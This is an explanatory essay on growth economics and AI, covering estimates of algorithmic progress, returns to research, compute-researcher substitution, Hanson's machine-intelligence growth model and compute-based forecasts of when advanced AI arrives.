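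The semi-endogenous explanation for falling research productivity, that progress gets harder as technology advances, has a long-standing rival. The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, describes a family of models in which a constant number of researchers per product can keep improving that product exponentially. As the population grows, companies develop more kinds of product, and the extra researchers spread out across them:

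growth rate of each product's efficiency = α × (researchers / number of products)

Here α is a constant. If the number of products rises in proportion to the number of researchers, growth stays steady however large the research workforce becomes. Companies keep adding products because each innovator needs a monopoly on something new to recover the cost of inventing it.

Bloom and colleagues chose narrow case studies partly to test whether spreading researchers across more products slows progress on each one. Research on chips alone rose 18-fold, so this can't explain why chips didn't improve faster. Trammell argues that the chip result doesn't settle the question, because companies may replace a product once it becomes too hard to improve.

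*Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) models growth in an economy where new product lines replace old ones. For example, makers of film cameras improved them for decades until they ran out of ideas, and then digital cameras opened up a new set of possible improvements. In the model, research productivity falls within each product line, but the economy keeps growing at a constant rate. When the model is fitted to US data, ending population growth of 1% a year lowers long-run growth in income per person only from 2% to 1.78%. In a semi-endogenous model, by contrast, growth would eventually stop if the number of researchers stopped growing.

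Their result depends on each new product starting at a quality proportional to the current average. If new products started at a fixed quality instead, average quality would stop growing and the model would become semi-endogenous. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from data whether research incentives change the long-run growth rate or only the level of productivity, because economies can take so long to adjust.

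Trammell found a different problem with second-wave models. Nearly all of them imply that a country could make growth explode by concentrating its researchers on a shrinking range of products. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting the variety of goods to early modern levels would be worth as much as a roughly hundredfold rise in living standards. It's hard to believe that every government and company has overlooked such an opportunity. Trammell's best guess is that research productivity has fallen mostly, but not entirely, because ideas are getting harder to find.

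The predicted effect of AI taking over research depends on the choice of theory. In a standard semi-endogenous model of the whole economy, enough automation of production and research leads to hyperbolic growth, which speeds up so fast that output would become infinite at a finite date. Trammell points out that forecasters of advanced AI have relied almost entirely on this kind of model, and worries that they have given it too much weight. Second-wave models widen the range of predicted outcomes in both directions.

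Progress could be slower if adding researchers to a single product brings severely diminishing returns, as in Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998). This assumption avoids the implausible gains from cutting variety, although *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls it empirically questionable. In the extreme case, each product has a maximum rate of improvement, however many human or AI researchers work on it. Economic growth would still keep accelerating after full automation, because robots could build more robots and do so more efficiently each year, but perhaps only slowly. If the maximum rate were 5% a year, the economy's growth rate would take about 14 years to double.

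Economies may have wasted most of their research on needless product variety. If so, AI researchers that coordinated on a few products could produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell considers this much less plausible than a limit on the speed of improvement. He observes that perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes.

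## What drives algorithmic progress in AI?

Researchers disagree about how fast AI algorithms have improved, as well as why. Economists who study chips argue mainly about the causes of progress, because they can measure the progress itself by counting transistors. For AI, published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from less than twofold to tenfold. Every estimate of the returns to research, r, starts from that gain, so the disagreement also affects estimates of r.

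### Holding performance fixed

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by picking a level of performance and finding how much compute each year's best method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, with AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that started the current wave of interest in the field, as the standard. They retrained later networks from public code and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra drew on this figure in an early forecast of advanced AI.

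The result is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, the compute needed for a given quality fell 61-fold in three years, so efficiency doubled every six months. The method also starts counting only once some system has reached the chosen standard, which leaves out the research that made such performance possible, so Hernandez and Brown thought their figure could be a large underestimate.

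Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, turned to text prediction and relied mostly on published results. They fitted variants of this equation to 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

prediction error = a × (N × e^(nt))^(−p) + b × (D × e^(mt))^(−q)

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text, t is time in years, and the other letters are fitted parameters. Each year, a unit of model size becomes more effective at rate n, and a unit of training text at rate m. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so its efficiency grows at rate n + m.

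The compute needed to reach a given level of error halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Forecasters usually round it to threefold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

The equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate over time, so the fit cannot show whether time, researchers or compute produced the gain. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed at particular dates. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but other dates made little difference, and the test was too weak to detect small changes. They also warn that developers introduced better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Their estimated rate implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold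 between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold.

### Why newer estimates are higher and wider

Models now exhaust most benchmarks within a year or two, which leaves too short a record to measure a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks into one capability score for 179 models, the method behind Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. To separate algorithms from compute, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within a family only compute varies, and the score rose by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. After subtracting that effect, the leading models still improved by 0.297 a year. Dividing one number by the other gives the yearly gain in efficiency:

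e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta's openly released LLaMA series. The estimated gain is about fourfold a year using LLaMA 2 alone and about 20-fold using LLaMA 3.1. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1 (no progress) to 50. The less a family's scores rise with compute, the more of the overall improvement the calculation attributes to algorithms, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why the LLaMA 3.1 scores rose so little with compute.

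The estimates also cover different parts of the work. The 2024 study covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as reinforcement learning. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that those later stages add a further threefold gain a year, which makes ninefold when multiplied by the threefold gain from pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates for all stages together, 3.5-fold from Whitfill and colleagues and tenfold from a 2026 article by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. Tadepalli adds an estimate for the cost of running a finished model, based on about a year and a half of prices for openly available models and excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

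| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | none given |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training, many benchmarks | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages, time horizon | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
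| Model prices, cited by Tadepalli | Running cost, science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |

The ranges overlap so much that the estimates don't strictly contradict each other, but the data are far too imprecise to treat threefold a year as a known constant. Outsiders also have only rough estimates of the training compute used for models released since 2024, so the most recent progress is the hardest to measure.

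### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these methods assume that an algorithm is equally efficient whatever the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested that assumption while trying to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They began with ablation experiments, in which they replaced one part of a modern model with its older equivalent and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same prediction error.

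Most parts each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The biggest change of the period was from the LSTM, a common design for language models before 2017, to the transformer, which today's models use. On small models, that change and all the later refinements together cut the compute needed 7.9-fold. Multiplying their individual gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for improvements the experiments left out, such as better training text, raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a gap of nearly 300-fold.

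To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and compared how quickly their errors fell as compute grew. The transformer's error fell faster. To match it at a modest level of accuracy an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much. Suppose the error, apart from the part that no model can remove, falls in proportion to C^(−x) for an LSTM and C^(−y) for a transformer, where C is training compute and y is larger than x. Then

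gain from switching to a transformer ∝ C^(y/x − 1)

The gain from some algorithmic changes rises with the size of the training run. At 2023 compute budgets, the extrapolated gain from switching from an LSTM to an early transformer is 352-fold. Balancing model size and training data better gives a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and the other changes counted give only 2.6-fold combined. These gains multiply to about 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose gains depend on the size of the training run, account for 88% of the total.

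Much of what looks like steady invention could therefore be the result of steady spending. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at that pace, the advantage of a modern transformer over an LSTM grows 63% a year even if nobody invents anything. Measured against an ordinary transformer instead, the same series of models shows no yearly gain. If the advantage over an LSTM follows a power law, these growth rates make it proportional to C^0.35, where C is training compute. This part of algorithmic progress would then slow from 63% to about 27% a year if compute grew only twofold a year, and would stop if compute stopped growing.

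This affects the formula for effective compute, which multiplies spending by algorithmic efficiency as though they were independent, because a slowdown in training budgets would reduce both. It also weakens the earlier argument that developers with $1,000 to spend will gradually catch up. In the smallest training runs Gundlach and colleagues consider, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold Moore's law would give.

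Cunningham and colleagues regard this as conclusive evidence against the simple formula. The direction of the finding looks secure because the gap between the two designs widened within the range of the experiments. The size of the effect is much less certain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and the extrapolation reaches budgets about a million times larger than those at which the fitted curves begin. An earlier version of the study, which Tadepalli cites, put the total gain at 6,930-fold, twice the current figure. But the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total when the difference between the curves is 25% larger or smaller. The study has no experiments on training data, and it ends in 2023, before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning.

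Cunningham and colleagues point out that growing budgets may have led researchers to find algorithms suited to large training runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. The historical pattern would then overstate how much a freeze on compute would slow algorithmic progress.

### Researchers, experiments or the passage of time

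The size of a training run affects how much a known algorithm helps. Finding new algorithms takes researchers and compute for experiments, and some discoveries may not be possible until other fields advance.

AI companies spend so much on research that they probably don't believe algorithms improve on a fixed schedule, though their spending can't show whether they are right. In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. Researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to another estimate.

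Some progress that seems to come with time actually comes from research elsewhere. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated regularly since 2013. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Neural networks had been developed largely outside computer chess, so anyone counting only the people who work on Stockfish would miss most of the research behind that jump. In a statistical fit, the gain would then appear as an effect of time, or as luck. The time trend in wartime production costs raised the same problem.

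One way to combine researchers and experiment compute into a single research input is to weight each by its share of spending. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which total research effort rises when that input rises 1%. This gives

growth of research input = (staff share × staff growth) + (compute share × compute growth)

Tadepalli reports a calculation by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who assume that compute accounts for two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year, while staff grows 2.3-fold. Weighting the continuous growth rates by spending share gives 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so research input grows about 3.2-fold a year.

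### Estimates of the returns to research

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input gives a reliable r only if both have grown steadily. Erdil and colleagues instead recommend fitting the law of motion to the whole record, allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. For Stockfish they find an r of 0.83, so doubling cumulative research input makes the program about 1.8 times as efficient. Tadepalli calculates a 95% interval of 0.53 to 1.12 from their margin of error. *GATE* summarises their results across several kinds of software, including computer vision, as an r of about 1.25.

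Later estimates in Tadepalli's survey include 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of their ranges include 1, the threshold for acceleration once AI does all the research, but the range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21.

These ranges reflect uncertainty within each method but leave out much of the uncertainty about what to count as research. The table below divides three efficiency growth rates by three growth rates for research input, all from the sources above.

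| Research input and its yearly growth | r if efficiency grows 2.1-fold a year | 3-fold | 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector, 23% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI's staff, 2.3-fold | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Staff and experiment compute combined, 3.2-fold | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

r varies more down a column than along a row. The top row probably measures the wrong thing, because most workers in the sector are not improving the leading models, but it is hard to choose between the other two. Some of the efficiency gain may also come from larger training runs. If research were credited only with the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, r would fall below 0.1 with the combined input. That is an extreme case, since it ignores better data and all gains since 2023.

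Erdil and colleagues give several reasons why the data on research effort are so weak. Studies of software often count people and leave out the growth in computing power for experiments, which makes r look too high. Spending figures can make r look too low, because real research input grows more slowly than the budget when an industry is already spending heavily. Part of any further increase goes on higher pay for the same people, and new recruits may be less productive than existing staff. Bloom and colleagues had the same difficulty with older technologies. They had good data on the falling price of light, but dropped the case because they could not add up all the research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that had contributed to the fall.

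### Can researchers substitute for compute?

Adding staff and compute together, as the third row of the table does, leaves open what happens if one grows much faster than the other. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. When σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing compute. When it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra researchers without extra compute achieve nothing. A common formula for combining researchers L and experiment compute E is

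R = (½ L^s + ½ E^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose a laboratory had ten times as many researchers, human or AI, and the same compute. Starting from L = E = 1, its research input would be about 4.6 times as large if σ were 2.58, but the increase would shrink to nothing as σ approached zero.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using changes in the price of compute relative to research labour. Tadepalli reports that their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all research compute, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted only experiments at the scale of the leading models. A company that minimises its costs can't have a negative σ, so the second result is best understood as zero.

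The two results can differ this much because leading models keep growing. Suppose, for illustration, that compute becomes 30% cheaper relative to pay each year and companies double the compute per researcher. They appear to be readily replacing labour with compute, and σ comes out at about 1.9. Now suppose that leading models also double in size each year. Relative to pay, a full-scale experiment then costs 1.4 times as much as the year before (0.7 × 2), but each researcher can still run the same number of them. Because the price has changed and the number of experiments per researcher hasn't, σ is zero. Both calculations use the same purchases and differ only in whether they measure compute in arithmetic operations or full-scale experiments.

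The right unit depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. In a single small run, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM looks modest, and some useful methods might even perform worse at that size. But Gundlach and colleagues detected that the transformer's advantage grows with scale by comparing a series of runs, all far smaller than a leading model's. Small runs have also misled researchers. An influential 2020 study recommended too little training data for large models, partly because its own models were too small. The true σ for most research probably lies between the two estimates, since some ideas need full-scale tests and others don't. Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

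### What laboratories could publish

Researchers cannot learn much more from the public data by using better statistical methods. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could measure and release. On efficiency, they ask for the training compute of models since 2024. They also ask for efficiency measurements at several scales, which would show how much of the gain depends on large training runs.

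To measure research input, they want staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior people from senior ones, because public headcounts mix them together. They also want figures for how much compute each kind of experiment uses. Total research budgets would help too, if companies supplied their own price index, because no standard index works when compute gets cheaper every year and wages don't.

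The largest gap in the data is what companies spend on running AI systems that do research themselves, which none of them publish. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that compute contributes much, research input is now growing faster than staff numbers, and estimates of r based only on staff will be too high.

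These records would still show inputs rising together. To separate their effects, a company could randomly assign teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of extra people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If only doubling both helped much, researchers and compute would be complements, which would support the lower estimate of σ. If doubling either one helped almost as much as doubling both, that would support the higher estimate. If doubling both made little difference, that would suggest the rate of progress depends mostly on time. Managers who want larger budgets have a reason to exaggerate, so a few randomised trials would be more informative than many such answers.

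## How much did the assumption matter in Hanson's model of machine intelligence?

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, the economist Robin Hanson's revision of a paper he first released in 1998, calculates how machine workers would affect economic growth under both assumptions. Technology improves at fixed rates in his main model and with production in a variant, while the rest of the economy works the same way. When machines take over a small part of human work, the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 14 years in the main model, but to 13 months in the variant. Most of that difference depends on how Hanson fitted the variant to past data.

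### Earlier arguments about who does the research

The idea that computers would speed up their own improvement is older than Hanson's model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every four years. He assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial:

dc/dt = R × x

growth rate of x = 0.173 × c

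Here c is the size of the computer science community and x is computing power per dollar, both starting at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers, as a fraction of what it would cost at the start to match the whole human community. The constant 0.173 gives a four-year doubling time as long as c stays at 1. As machines join the community, the price of computing falls faster, and the same budget buys more machines.

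With R at 0.1, the community becomes infinitely large after about 11 years. Cutting that budget to a tenth delays this only to about 21 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but still expected the community to grow at least 100-fold in the first 11 years with R at 0.1. If computing power per dollar had kept doubling every four years, the community would have been only about four times as large by then on the same budget, and 100-fold growth would have taken about 30 years.

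In the law of motion, these equations correspond to a λ of 1 and a β of 0, so improvements never get harder to find. With constant spending and a λ of 1, the explosion still happens for any β below 1, though later. Solomonoff suspected he had been too cautious about λ, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas much more fully than separate scientists can.

Yudkowsky (1996) gave a shorter version in a post to the Extropians mailing list. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are computers, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, for a total of four years. He also used the argument in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, where he called it pessimistic because it counted only faster thinking, not better thinking.

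Hanson (1996) replied that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the link between doublings and the researchers' own time. In *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he objected that the pace of doubling had not risen with the number of hardware researchers over the previous half-century. Bloom and colleagues' later findings on chip research support this historical claim. They rule out a rate proportional to the number of researchers, but still allow a weaker link between research and progress.

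In the same discussion, Sullivan (1998) pointed out that engineers already used computers to design new chips, so the historical doubling rate included some of this feedback. He saw no reason for the next step to make growth explosive instead of exponential. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, and that nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever.

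### Hanson's economy with fixed rates

Twelve days after that exchange, Hanson announced the first version of his model, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). It starts from a standard equation for the output of an economy:

Y = A × L^α × K^κ × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labour consists of human workers plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson set α to 0.25, κ to 0.5 and γ to 0.02. They add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%.

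Investors add ordinary capital until its return falls to the interest rate, which makes K grow as fast as output. The number of computers grows faster, at the growth rate of output plus the rate at which computer prices fall. Combining these growth rates gives

growth of output = (growth of A + α × population growth + γ × fall in computer prices) / (1 − κ − γ)

Hanson assumed that general technology improves 1% a year, the population grows 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of 34.7%. As long as machines are too expensive to replace people, output grows at a familiar rate:

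(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / 0.48 = 4.3% a year

Once machines are cheap enough to do people's jobs, investors can expand the workforce as easily as they buy computers. In the formula, labour's 0.25 moves from α to γ:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / 0.23 = 45% a year

The economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. Wages, which used to rise with output per person, now fall as fast as computer prices. People's total income can still rise quickly if they own a constant share of capital. If customers insisted on human workers for some services, so that α fell only to 0.05, the doubling time would be 27 months.

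Almost all of the 45% growth comes from the assumed fall in computer prices, even though the model has prices falling at the same rate before and after machines replace workers. If prices halved every four years after the transition, growth would be about 25%, and if they stopped falling, it would be 4.3%.

This dependence comes partly from Hanson's cautious exponents. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use exponents that add up to 1, so doubling every input doubles output. They find that investment in more machines could then raise growth above 30% a year without any technological progress, provided an AI system that replaces one worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its output.

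### How the fixed rate sets the date and length of the transition

In Hanson's model, machines start to replace people when their cost falls to the level of human wages, not on a date when someone invents machine intelligence. If machine prices halve every two years and wages rise 2.8% a year, a machine that costs ten times the human wage becomes competitive after about six years. If prices halve every four years, it takes about 11 years.

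In the simplest model, machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson also built a version in which people have a larger advantage in some jobs than in others, so machines take over gradually. Machines could go from doing 25% of job types to doing 75% in four years if people's advantage were three times as large in the 75th-percentile job as in the 25th, computer prices halved every two years, and output per person grew 22% a year.

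This shift requires output per person to rise ninefold relative to the cost of computers, and most of that rise comes from computers getting cheaper. If output per person grew only 2.8% a year, as it did before the transition, the shift would take about six years instead of four. With that slower growth and computer prices halving only every four years, it would take about 11 years. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that Hanson left out any speed-up in technology as the economy grows faster, which would make the transition even shorter.

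### Why Hanson chose fixed rates

A few days after Hanson's announcement, Doug Bailey (1998), a reader on the mailing list, asked whether endogenous growth theory might better suit an economy with advanced AI. Hanson (1998) replied that endogenous growth models produce a wider range of growth rates and that economists agree less on how to build them. He had chosen fixed rates so that nobody could accuse him of having "cooked" the large speed-up, which Bailey thought was a good reason. Hanson later described the fixed-rate model as more of a lower bound on growth than the closest match to reality.

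Fixed rates were a sensible choice for showing that machine workers could transform growth, since critics could not blame the result on an unusual theory of technology. But they give a lower bound on growth only if technology would otherwise improve at least as fast. If research budgets stopped growing, or chips approached a physical limit, computer prices could fall more slowly than Hanson assumed, and growth could be well below 45%. His hardware assumption has held up so far, since Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar doubles slightly faster than every two years.

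### The learning-by-doing variant

The revised paper includes what Hanson calls the simplest endogenous growth model, in which technology improves with experience, as in Wright's law:

A ∝ (cumulative output)^φ

computer price ∝ (cumulative stock of computers)^(−ψ)

On a steady path, cumulative output grows as fast as output itself, so general technology improves at φ times the growth rate of output. To match the 1% improvement in the main model, φ has to be about 0.23.

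The paper's next step contains a slip, in which computer prices fall at ψ times the growth rate of output. With Hanson's ψ of 0.89 and growth of 4.3%, prices would fall only 3.8% a year, far short of the historical 34.7%. Matching that would take a ψ of about 8, but Hanson requires ψ to be below 1.

His final formula is nevertheless correct, because it follows from the rule as he first states it. Prices depend on the stock of computers, which grows much faster than output. If g is the growth rate of output and p is the rate at which computer prices fall, the stock grows at g + p. Therefore

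p = ψ × (g + p), which gives p = g × ψ / (1 − ψ)

With ψ at 0.89, prices fall about eight times as fast as output grows, as they should. Cheaper computers lead to more computers, and the added experience makes them cheaper again. Putting both rules into the growth equation gives Hanson's result:

g = α × population growth / (1 − κ − φ − γ / (1 − ψ))

Hanson then moved a small part of labour's share to computers, cutting α from 0.25 to 0.241 and raising γ from 0.02 to 0.029. For this and similar changes, the table compares the steady doubling times of output in the variant and the main model.

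| Labour's share, α | Denominator in the variant | Doubling time, learning by doing (years) | Doubling time, fixed rates (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.250 | 0.087 | 16.1 | 16.1 |
| 0.248 | 0.069 | 12.8 | 15.5 |
| 0.245 | 0.042 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| 0.242 | 0.015 | 2.8 | 14.0 |
| 0.241 | 0.006 | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| 0.240 | −0.003 | no steady path | 13.6 |

At 0.241 the doubling time is 13 months. At 0.24 the denominator is negative, so steady growth is impossible and the growth rate keeps rising. Machines need to take over only about 4% of labour's share to reach this point.

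### Why such a small change has such a large effect

In the variant, population growth is the only source of growth from outside the model. Multiplied by labour's share, it contributes 0.25 × 1.5%, or 0.375% a year. To produce growth of 4.3%, the formula's denominator must start at 0.087. Each percentage point of output that moves from labour to computers lowers the denominator by 0.01 / (1 − ψ), or about 0.09, so a single point is enough to bring it to zero.

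Tiny differences in the other parameters matter just as much. Hanson's doubling time of 13 months after the change depends on the unrounded values of φ and ψ, 0.2321 and 0.8894. The rounded values he prints give about 15 months. If φ were 0.227, the economy would double every 17 years before the change rather than every 16, a difference that would be hard to detect in historical data. After the change, it would double every 25 months rather than every 13.

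The parameters are also extreme because Hanson attributed all past progress to experience. A ψ of 0.89 means each doubling of the cumulative stock of computers cuts their price by 46%. Lafond and colleagues found reductions of only 4 to 14% per doubling in their wartime production data, alongside a substantial time trend.

If half of the progress in both computers and general technology would have happened without added experience, refitting the variant to the same history gives a φ of 0.12 and a ψ of 0.44. Cutting labour's share to 0.241 then reduces the doubling time from 16 years to 13, close to the fixed-rate result. Steady growth still eventually becomes impossible, but only after machines take over about 77% of labour's share, instead of 4%. The conclusion that full automation leads to accelerating growth is therefore much more robust than the conclusion that a little automation does.

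The 13-month figure also describes an economy that has already settled onto its new steady path, so it doesn't show when such growth would arrive. Near the threshold, settling takes a very long time because experience has to build up first. If labour's share fell to 0.241 and stayed there, growth would rise at once from 4.3% to about 5%, the same as with fixed rates. It would then take more than a century to reach 10%, even if interest rates stayed constant. In the first decades after a small amount of automation, the two versions of the model would be hard to tell apart.

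### Production is not the same as research

Hanson's variant makes progress endogenous, but technology improves as a by-product of making things and using computers, not because anyone decides to do research. The variant would therefore predict no slowdown if governments and companies halved their research budgets while output stayed the same, and no speed-up if an AI company moved a million machine workers from ordinary jobs into research. Solomonoff's older equations are closer to the research-driven view, because in them spending pays for researchers, who determine how fast computing improves.

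The two approaches agree as long as research takes a constant share of output. If λ is also 1, φ plays the same role as the returns to research, r, so Hanson's result can be checked against a model with explicit research spending. Erdil and Besiroglu show that growth accelerates in such a model if the sum of r and the exponents of all the inputs that investment can increase exceeds 1. For the whole American economy, they use an r of about 0.32, based on work by Bloom and colleagues.

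Before machines replace workers, investment can increase only ordinary capital and computers, whose exponents in Hanson's model add up to 0.52. Adding an r of 0.32 gives 0.84, which is below the threshold of 1, so growth does not accelerate. After full replacement, investment can increase labour too, and the total rises to 1.09. That is only slightly above the threshold, and an r below 0.23 would bring the total below it. Including the faster progress in computers, which this calculation leaves out, would raise the total.

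## How did research-driven models change forecasts of when advanced AI arrives?

Hanson's model assumes that people can build machines able to do human jobs, and predicts only when those machines will become cheap enough. Later forecasters have tried to estimate when such machines will be built. They estimate how much effective compute it would take to train AI that can do all cognitive work, and when developers will have it. The best-known forecast with fixed growth rates had a median date of 2053. In 2023 Tom Davidson let the rates depend on research spending and AI labour instead, and the median moved to 2043. Progress has since been faster than in either forecast, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than the forecasters assumed.

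### Biological Anchors

Researchers have long forecast AI's arrival by comparing computers with brains. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Early estimates compared a computer's speed with the brain's. In her 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computing it would take to train a system with the brain's abilities. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution.

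Davidson describes Ajeya Cotra's forecast in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a summary of his later work. The forecast starts from the training compute that would have been enough to train advanced AI with the algorithms of 2020. Algorithmic progress lowers this requirement at a steady exponential rate. Meanwhile, the largest training run grows because chips improve at another steady rate and developers spend more. Advanced AI arrives when the largest run meets the requirement.

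The requirement is the most speculative part. Cotra took a weighted average of several comparisons, including one based on the human brain and a far larger one based on every animal brain in evolutionary history. Davidson, who used the same distribution, gives its median as about 10^36 operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, needed about 10^23. If effective compute grows at a constant rate, then

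years until arrival = log(required compute / current compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander puts Cotra's expected growth at 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a gap of 10^13 would close in about 23 years. Her median date implies that it would take 33 years, partly because her model caps what a developer will spend on one training run.

To forecast algorithmic progress, Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months, and from an older study of six fields with doubling times of 13 to 36 months. She assumed slower progress than in image recognition because researchers in those fields could work directly on a clear benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She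 settled on roughly 30% a year, a doubling time of about 2.6 years, and wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main component of her forecasting model.

### How Davidson's model works

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it could readily do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the changes needed to automate a task within a year. The report defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of these tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. The first 20% is worth about $10 trillion a year, since roughly half of the world's output of about $100 trillion pays for labour.

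His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as 20% automation does, although he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. Comparing brains suggests a small gap, because the human brain has only about three times as many synapses as a chimpanzee's, and a model three times as large needs about ten times the training compute if its training data grow in proportion. But AI has large advantages over people at some tasks and few at others, so it could take over a fifth of the work long before it could do the rest. Machines may have already taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that people did in 1700 without coming close to doing them all.

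The model then simulates how quickly developers cross this gap. It applies the law of motion separately to hardware and software, with research spending determining the input to each. The default value of r, the returns to research, is 1.25 for software. Developers also spend more on the largest training run, partly by giving it a growing share of the world's AI chips.

AI adds to the research workforce before it can do every research task. When AI automates 20% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 25% more human labour. AI can also do far more work on the automated tasks than people did, but the tasks it still can't do limit the overall speedup. Davidson estimates that research would go about 1.3 times as fast with 20% of tasks automated and 1.8 times as fast with 40%.

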